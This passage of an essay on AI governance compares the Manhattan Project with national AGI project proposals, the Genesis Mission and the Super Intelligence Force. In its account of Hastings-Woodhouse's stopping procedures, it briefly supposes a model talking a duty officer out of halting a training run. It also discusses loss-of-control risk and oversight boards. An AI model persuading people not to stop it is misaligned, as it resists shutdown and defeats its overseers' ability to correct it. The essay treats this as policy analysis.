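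Szilard sent the petition through official channels to avoid breaking security rules. Compton passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July. The petition ended up in Stimson's office files, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

Not everyone at the laboratory agreed with the signers. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46 percent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26 percent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb however it thought best. The term "military demonstration" was ambiguous and may have included what happened at Hiroshima.

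### Igniting the atmosphere

The project also had to judge whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting Oppenheimer held in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a fission explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person.

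Hans Bethe soon found that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and a fusion reaction can spread only if it produces heat faster than the air loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report issued in 1946. They made assumptions that favored ignition and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures far above any a fission bomb could reach. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

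The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and they had good reason to believe it before Trinity. But the people assessing the danger were also building the bomb, and secrecy left almost nobody else who could check them. There is also no good record of how small the risk had to be. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of about three in a million, but Bethe said the calculations had never produced such a probability. On the eve of the test, Fermi annoyed Groves by offering bets, probably as a joke, on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

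### No procedure for stopping

The project's reviews could end work on a single method, as happened with the centrifuge, but nobody had the job of asking whether the whole project should continue if Germany was no longer a rival. Goudsmit's findings went to Groves, who had orders to build the bomb and the strongest interest in treating the findings as provisional.

The closest thing to a proposal for an outside review came in March 1945, when James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result. He suggested that a few independent scientists review the project. Stimson answered by giving Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already working on it.

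*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a stopping procedure for a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. It recommends fixed risk thresholds that halt development, checkpoints at which staff must show that it is safe to go on, and a board with legal power to refuse permission to continue. It also recommends that project leaders keep open the option of giving up the goal. The Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee was somewhat like such a board, but its members had chosen the plants themselves and met to get them finished.

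The usual reply is that the project still had a reason to continue, because its purpose by then was to end the war with Japan. There is considerable evidence for this. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb, and the general view was that the best target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. In September 1944, two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration. While Franck's committee was writing, American troops were fighting on Okinawa and the armed forces were planning to invade Japan that autumn. Stopping in December 1944 would have meant abandoning plants that were mostly paid for and a weapon that might shorten the war.

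A proper review that winter would therefore probably have let the work go on. It might still have changed something, because building a bomb to deter Hitler is different from building one to drop on a country that had none. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the program's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. If officials had formally considered that question in December 1944, the Chicago scientists could have had seven months to argue about a demonstration. Instead, Franck's report reached Washington eleven days after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation.

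## Proposals for a national AGI project

AI researchers in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government crash program for advanced AI before anyone proposed one to Congress. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, the idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. That November, a congressional commission made such a program its top recommendation. Both proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, but Aschenbrenner's borrows its single command, gathered scientists and guarded site, while the commission's borrows its contracts with industry and priority rating.

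### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner used "situational awareness" to mean that governments and investors should recognize how soon AGI might arrive and what the United States would lose by falling behind (Fortune, 2025). AI researchers normally use the term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. He hoped the essay would warn American leaders as George Kennan's 1946 "Long Telegram" had warned them about the Soviet Union. He has since started a hedge fund, which presumably gives him a financial interest in being right about the pace of AI.

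The essay's chapter *IV. The Project* is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner expected some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He also expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Then something would frighten officials, perhaps a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, a model breaking into critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the American labs. Around 2026 or 2027, people in Washington would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He compared this with March 2020, when the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars within weeks.

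He also compares it with the slow start of the bomb project, including Fermi's $6,000 and the months in which an American committee ignored Britain's MAUD report. He says the government acted once most scientists believed a bomb was close. But the report's calculations, which Bush could take straight to Roosevelt, did the most to persuade Washington. This suggests that a government can commit to a project without a frightening demonstration if a trusted official makes the argument.

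Aschenbrenner thinks the government would probably deal with the labs as the Defense Department deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. He considers it less likely, but possible, that the Army would employ AI researchers itself. He expects the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility approved for handling highly classified intelligence. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electric power. The chapter ends with "See you in the desert, friends" and includes a photograph of Oppenheimer and Groves.

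Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the project to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which would cost about 3 percent of a year's US output. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US output in its peak year.

### Why he thinks the government must run it

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that a government project would be the only sane choice. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and doesn't think a chief executive should command it alone. He argues that governments have courts, legislatures and generals who refuse illegal orders, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

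This is a strange reason to copy the Manhattan Project, because Groves escaped most of those checks. Aschenbrenner seems to realize this, since he writes in a footnote that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the bomb, that the country probably should not repeat that secrecy, and that the Senate might confirm the new project's leaders. He is only partly right about who knew, because Vice President Henry Wallace and a few members of Congress did. He therefore wants the new project's leaders to have Groves's authority without the secrecy that protected it from Congress.

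Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify the project. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company could keep them from Chinese intelligence. A government project could vet and monitor researchers, restrict their freedom to leave and put guards around the data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that similarly concluded that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. But the Soviet spies at Los Alamos had legitimate access to what they gave away, and a few hundred researchers in a SCIF would pose the same problem.

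Aschenbrenner's argument about safety rests on competition between companies. A lab that stopped to investigate a worrying test result could lose its place to a rival, while a merged project with a clear lead could give up some of it to investigate. He gives the example of delaying a training run by three months because the measurements look ambiguous. But in that example the project also receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead, which would put it under pressure not to wait. He admits he is not confident the government would handle this well, but he thinks regulation would be too slow and startups would be worse.

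Finally, he wants the project to support international agreements. A close alliance might follow the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, roughly as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb.

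### What a merger would gain

The Manhattan Project never merged the companies that worked on it. The closest precedent for what Aschenbrenner describes is Los Alamos, which brought together scientists from many universities but depended on factories run by separate companies.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had previously found that the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold each year until the end of the decade. That would allow a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, more than 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that consolidation into a national project could make a run of that size possible by the end of 2027. It puts the annual cost at a smaller share of US output than NASA's during the Apollo program, which never reached 1 percent. This is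 much cheaper than Aschenbrenner's trillions. The 2027 date presumably depends on an early start.

Putting the existing computers under one organization, without much extra government help, would bring scaling forward by about a year. With training compute quadrupling annually, a year's lead means four times the computing power, about what merging four equally large labs would provide. That is a considerable advantage, but a larger training run does not guarantee AGI, whereas Groves could calculate that enough enriched uranium would make a bomb.

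A merger might also end the parallel approaches that competition now provides. Rival labs duplicate much of each other's work, but each can pursue an idea that the others have rejected, as Abelson did at the Navy with thermal diffusion. Aschenbrenner wants to combine the best scientists and every available chip, but he does not explain how the merged lab would decide which methods to keep. It could run several methods in parallel, as Groves did at Oak Ridge, but someone would have to insist on paying for them.

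*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AGI becomes an input to thousands of products, a government could keep its military secrets without controlling the whole AGI industry.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise. All twelve members voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (USCC, 2024), which it submitted on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and ..." AGI.

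The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The Washington Times (2024) and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the verb as "usurp", so an early release may have contained a slip.) It asks Congress for two specific measures:

- "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money to pay AI, cloud and data center companies
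- an instruction to the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem"

Multiyear authority matters because federal agencies can usually commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, often for a single year. A company is unlikely to build a data center for one year's orders. With multiyear authority, an agency can agree to buy for several years, and the contractor can plan and borrow accordingly. Bush asked Roosevelt for a similar freedom in December 1942.

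### What a DX rating does

The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews every few years. Most Defense Department orders carry the lower of the system's two ratings, DO. The Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary reserves DX for a few programs of the highest national urgency. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to the armored trucks that American troops in Iraq needed for protection against roadside bombs.

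A supplier generally has to accept a rated order and meet its delivery date, even if other customers have to wait. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, which go ahead of unrated ones. The supplier must also put the same rating on its own orders for parts, which passes the priority down the supply chain.

Suppose a manufacturer of large transformers has a two-year waiting list, and the government places a DX order for a transformer for a data center. If the manufacturer cannot fill every order on time, it has to build that one before the ones it promised to electric utilities. Its steel supplier also has to give priority to the steel for that transformer. The Act protects the manufacturer if the utilities sue over the delay.

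A DX rating, like the AAA rating that Groves used, only determines which customers a supplier serves first. It brings no money, although MeriTalk says it would give AI programs top funding and resources.

The commission would apply the DX rating much more widely than Groves applied AAA, which covered only individual orders. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, memory, transformers, gas turbines and cooling equipment for several competing companies. All DX orders rank equally, so the rating could not determine which company's order is filled first. Thordarson Electric had this problem with its AAA orders in 1944, and the Manhattan District had to take over its scheduling. An AI program with DX ratings would probably need an office to schedule suppliers' production in the same way, but the commission does not propose one.

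The rating also cannot compel foreign factories to produce more. The government could tell Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, to serve the program first, but another company, TSMC, makes most of those chips in Taiwan.

### Contracts without a Groves

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios that the program would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch" (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had both relied on contracts with industry.

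The wartime contractors worked within a larger organization under Groves, who could settle disputes between them. The government also owned everything they produced, whereas the commission's recommendation does not mention who would own the AI. If "acquiring" AGI means that the government gets its own system, the program would resemble Hanford. If it only means that an American company has one, the government would be helping to pay for a product that the company could sell.

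The recommendation also does not name a director or responsible agency, set a budget or deadline, or propose a central laboratory or secrecy rules. The commission was advising Congress on dozens of subjects and had little room to design an organization. The two measures it specified, contracts and priority, would mostly help companies that were already building data centers, and would not establish who could order those companies to stop or change course.

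Axios asked whether the commissioners had considered warnings that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront risks along the way. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret, partly to avoid provoking Germany. The commission instead called for a race publicly, in a document that both Congress and Chinese officials could read.

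### The evidence that China is racing

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters on the day of the report's release that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report for evidence of this. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He argued that the commission had not shown that China had an AGI program, but he did not claim that China had none.

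Lovely also looked at the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set the goals of leading the world in AI and building a domestic industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his conversion. A commercial forecast he cites already put the Chinese market at $155 billion in 2030. He concludes that the plan describes ordinary industrial growth, which seems right for 2017. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

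His other complaints are about competence. The report refers to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and describes OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. He also thinks its definition of AGI contradicts itself, because a system that only equals people does not surpass the best of them at every task. With a contradictory definition, nobody could tell when a program whose single goal is AGI had succeeded.

The commission's own chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), finds that China is advancing rapidly but having "mixed success" in AI, and that the United States leads in AI models, total computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips. The commissioners also blame China's state-directed system for inefficiency, which is in tension with a proposal for a state-directed American program. The chapter gives examples of Chinese national programs that worked,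 including Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. These examples show that China could organize an AGI program, but not that it had done so.

In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argued that Chinese policy favored long-term development goals and that American companies were the ones pursuing superintelligence. In December 2025, Reuters's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a secret Chinese program whose participants compared it with the bomb project. The program aimed to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. According to Asia Times, which summarized the Reuters report, Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. The engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025,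 but it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for production was 2028, though sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

Such a machine would remove one of the main limits on Chinese AI, so the program is relevant to any race. But its engineers were trying to reproduce equipment that the Dutch company ASML already sells, and a government can reasonably pay for that without believing that AGI is near.

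Claims about a Chinese AGI program go back further than the commission. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes New Yorker reporting that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at other meetings and promised proof but never supplied it. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a program, and one later called the claim a "sales pitch".

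The story shows that Altman, who stood to receive the money, used the comparison seven years before the commission did, and that the government checked his claim and could not confirm it. Kanchwala suggests that Altman may have invented the threat, but Altman could instead have believed a rumor. The story cannot show what China has done since 2017.

Kuiken addressed the problem of evidence by arguing that the country should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Compton reasoned much the same way about Germany in 1942. This is a sensible attitude toward an uncertain threat, but no discovery about China could count against it, so a program started on this basis would have to be ended for some other reason.

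### Building in a way to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to reduce the dangers if the government centralizes AGI development, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether it should. She notes that the government might not need to nationalize the labs. Under the Defense Production Act, it could require companies to accept contracts, and it could claim so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act allows this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

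Her case for a single project is close to Aschenbrenner's. A company that promises to pause at some level of danger has a reason to weaken the promise if its rivals keep going. A government project could set one threshold without pressure from domestic competitors.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

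Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The request would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it could talk them out of stopping the run. Keeping the run paused would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Pauses would be time-limited partly to protect against saboteurs, since a spy could also claim to be worried about safety.

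At fixed points, such as before the main stage of training or before using a new model for the project's own research, the team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a convincing case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

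She also proposes a formal process for dissent, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside the objector's chain of command would review the complaint, and the objector could stay anonymous by sending a representative. Szilard had no such process in 1945 and depended on Groves to pass on his petition.

These procedures would work badly under Groves's kind of compartmentalization. Someone who can stop a training run needs to understand what would make it dangerous. At Oak Ridge, engineers stored enriched uranium in water without knowing they had anything to report. The project would have to decide how much to tell its staff, and the tight security that Aschenbrenner wants would push it toward telling them less.

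A single project would still have foreign rivals, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the project's leaders might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken. Her board would therefore matter most when the race looked close, but a president would also be most tempted to overrule or replace it then.

### A national project among the alternatives

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a US National Project unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control over AI. In their scenario, based on accounts by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide.

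They compare this with three alternatives. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries develop ways to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them. "Light-Touch" leaves development to companies, with little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to attack rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
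|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or rulers become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. According to the ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, moving from light regulation to a national project reduces only misuse, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models. It makes war more likely, since other countries may see the project as a bid for domination, and makes a seizure of power more damaging.

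Aschenbrenner would presumably dispute the "High" rating for loss of control, since he expects a leading project to use its lead for safety work. The disagreement depends largely on how long that work takes. Epoch thinks pooling computers would gain about a year. Barnett and Scher believe learning to control superintelligence could take decades, in which case a year would make little difference. Someone who expects the problem to be much easier could reasonably prefer the project, but would still have to answer the concerns about war and concentrated power.

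They admit that their preferred halt also has serious difficulties. It would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI, and they do not regard it as a complete strategy. They also list questions a national project would have to answer, such as how to measure the American lead, how to bring in other developers, and how its leaders would recognize that the plan had become too dangerous. The commission's proposal, like the Manhattan Project, has no procedure for answering the last question.

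### Which wartime features the proposals take over

None of these proposals includes a hidden budget. Aschenbrenner rejects the idea, and the commission asks Congress for the money openly. None calls for several full-scale technical routes to AGI, although Oak Ridge depended on that strategy and the commission's contracts could unintentionally support it. The table compares the proposals. Its last column describes a scenario that Barnett and Scher oppose, based on their paper's executive summary.

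| Feature in 1942–45 | Aschenbrenner | USCC | Hastings-Woodhouse | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | Government chain of command, with Senate-confirmed leaders | Not specified | Government leadership, with a board that can refuse permission | US government |
| Hidden budget | Rejected | No; Congress funds the program openly | Not proposed | Not in summary |
| Gathered talent | Yes; leading labs merge | Not specified | Yes; one central project | Possibly, by bringing in other developers |
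| Isolated site | Secure site for a few hundred researchers | Not specified | Data centers cut off from outside networks | Not in summary |
| Industrial contracts | Yes, or a joint venture | Yes, multiyear, with DX ratings | Possible under the Defense Production Act | Not in summary |
| Parallel approaches | No; efforts combined | Not specified | For safety research only | Not in summary |
| Fixed goal | Superintelligence before rival states | AGI, loosely defined | AGI, with the option of giving it up | Advanced AI and US control of its development worldwide |

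## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

On 28 February 2025, three months after the commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project-like program, Energy Secretary Chris Wright held a news conference at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, as quoted in WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, and he added that it was critical for the United States to win this race too. Wright had visited Los Alamos earlier that week and toured Y-12 before the laboratory, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

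Wright had not yet set anything up, though. He was at Oak Ridge for a one-day event where more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried commercial AI models on their own research problems. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, stood beside him. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright called the collaboration between laboratories and technology companies an important step toward securing America's future. WPLN reports that he wanted new nuclear power at Oak Ridge mainly to run AI. He later wrote on X that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", as quoted in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. Unlike the project Groves directed, which had a staff and a budget, a race among companies and countries has no director.

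### An order about science

Wright's department got an actual program nine months later, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and credits the wartime project with laying the basis for the Energy Department and its laboratories. It compares the two efforts only in urgency and ambition, and does not propose to copy how the Army organized the work.

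The Genesis Mission also has a different purpose. It is supposed to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and the order never mentions AGI. The department is to gather the scientific data that government agencies have built up over decades and use it to train "scientific foundation models", large models that learn the general patterns in a field's data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would use the models to test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. In materials science, for example, a model might predict that a certain alloy will resist heat, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the result would improve the next prediction. Researchers would do all this on a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform.

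The order gave Wright 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories. Only the 270-day deadline called for something to work, and it required him just to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on one challenge. His first annual report to the President was due within a year. By the first anniversary the department had unveiled the platform and begun paying research teams to use it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

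The list of challenges grew from 26 in February 2026 to 33 in July. They include childhood cancer, the electric grid and old telescope data. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told an audience in Chicago that the ultimate goal is to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the country spends on research each year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that he and two laboratory directors resisted defining success by any single result.

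That is a sensible way to support science, since nobody knows which field AI will help most, but it makes the mission hard to judge. Everyone could tell whether the Trinity test had worked, while economists would probably disagree for years about whether research had become twice as productive. Stine objected to a Manhattan Project for energy because energy research had many goals and many customers, and that objection applies at least as well here. Genesis also has little in common with the parallel approaches at Oak Ridge, because its 297 projects mostly have different goals. If one fails, the others usually will not produce what it was meant to.

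### Who runs it, and who takes part

Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission within the Energy Department. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has "general leadership" of the mission. He coordinates the other agencies through an interagency council and can issue guidance to them, but they take part "consistent with applicable law and their respective missions". Wright can therefore direct his own laboratories but not other agencies such as NASA, while Kratsios can ask NASA to help but does not control its budget. In July 2026 the White House brought in more than 15 agencies. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20. The expansion added money and data, but also more officials who do not report to Wright.

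The department's 17 national laboratories supply supercomputers, instruments and much of the data. Several, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne (which grew out of the Chicago laboratory), began in the Manhattan Project. One of the July challenges directly continues the wartime work. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan by the Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, to use AI to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon parts, including nuclear ones.

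Many companies take part in Genesis Mission projects, but few lead them. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), universities lead 168 of the 278 projects selected that July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Yet 157 companies take part, compared with 142 universities. One reason, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, is that the department required large teams to have a private partner. Companies also provide AI models and computing through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which had 41 members from outside government in July and around 70 organizations by November.

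The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a second round of awards, made in October. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion machine to test ways of running the real one. A team led by Fermilab will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on software that runs particle accelerators on its own. These are substantial research projects, but none would produce a more capable general AI model than the companies already have.

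### Pledges and appropriations

The totals that officials announce for Genesis combine several kinds of support.

| Source | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Partly depends on later budgets |
| Energy Department's call for projects | $293 million | 278 projects selected in July; selection did not guarantee funding |
| Energy Department's second-phase awards, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 awards announced |
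| United States and Japan, June 2026 | $500 million each over five years | Subject to future appropriations |
| Eleven technology companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Credits and tools; no delivery period stated |

The amounts overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The Energy Department's awards, for example, are presumably part of the $5 billion. The largest project selected in July is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

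The Defense Department planned to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02 percent of US output, which is about $30 trillion. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US output in its peak year, more than twenty times as large a share.

Japan became the first foreign partner in June, and part of its contribution is also non-cash. Gil said in FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* that the commitment includes computing, data, facilities and expertise. The agreement also gives each country's researchers the same permissions and approvals as the other's own, which British scientists at Los Alamos and Columbia did not have.

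The $2.4 billion from companies is the hardest figure to interpret because the White House did not explain how it valued the contributions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. A company with spare computers can provide computing credits for less than their face value, so the pledges probably cost the donors less than the stated amounts. The pledges still matter to scientists who could not otherwise afford the computing. In July the department had counted just over $800 million in partner commitments, some of it direct funding. Since Gil's total in November was $2.5 billion, the October figure seems to include most of the July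 one.

The companies in Genesis, unlike those at Hanford, are giving the government something, partly because Congress has not provided as much money as the administration wanted. Seven provisions of the executive order depend on available appropriations. The White House asked Congress to set aside $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. The department was then operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December.

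"We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. He said he had no bigger priority than Congress and had been giving committees details and demonstrations for months. Stimson and Bush had to brief only seven members of Congress in 1944, whereas Gil has to persuade a majority in public. This is slower, but it lets members ask what they are paying for before the government has spent most of the money.

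### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's other new body is the Super Intelligence Force. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The government now uses the term for all AI, including the models in the Energy Department's October awards, and not just the future systems that Aschenbrenner meant by it.

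Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social network on 4 October. He put it in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and of dealing with consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant.

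The Force coordinates agencies and does not build anything itself. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as a laboratory. Its main product is a report due within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to press accounts of the charter, the report should cover AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It should also address whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

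At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the President's science advisers to study risks in three areas: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use threats, and the control of AI models. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force, which works with Clayton to stop foreign governments and criminals from misusing American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

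Clayton, a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed risk models with the financial industry. That is a reasonable precedent for overseeing companies that the government does not run, but those regulators also had enforcement powers. Under Clayton, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and won over $10 billion in penalties and repayments. Trump's announcement gave the Force no comparable power over AI labs.

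Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The Force's supporters could fairly answer that 120 days is a short time and that a government should study a problem before legislating. The closest wartime body is probably Stimson's Interim Committee, but it advised on a weapon the government already owned, while the Force is advising on other people's products.

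### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days before Trump announced the Force, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch with him. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* describes an agreement to hold outside reviews, assess risks and run internal checks on what the companies' models can do and how they behave.

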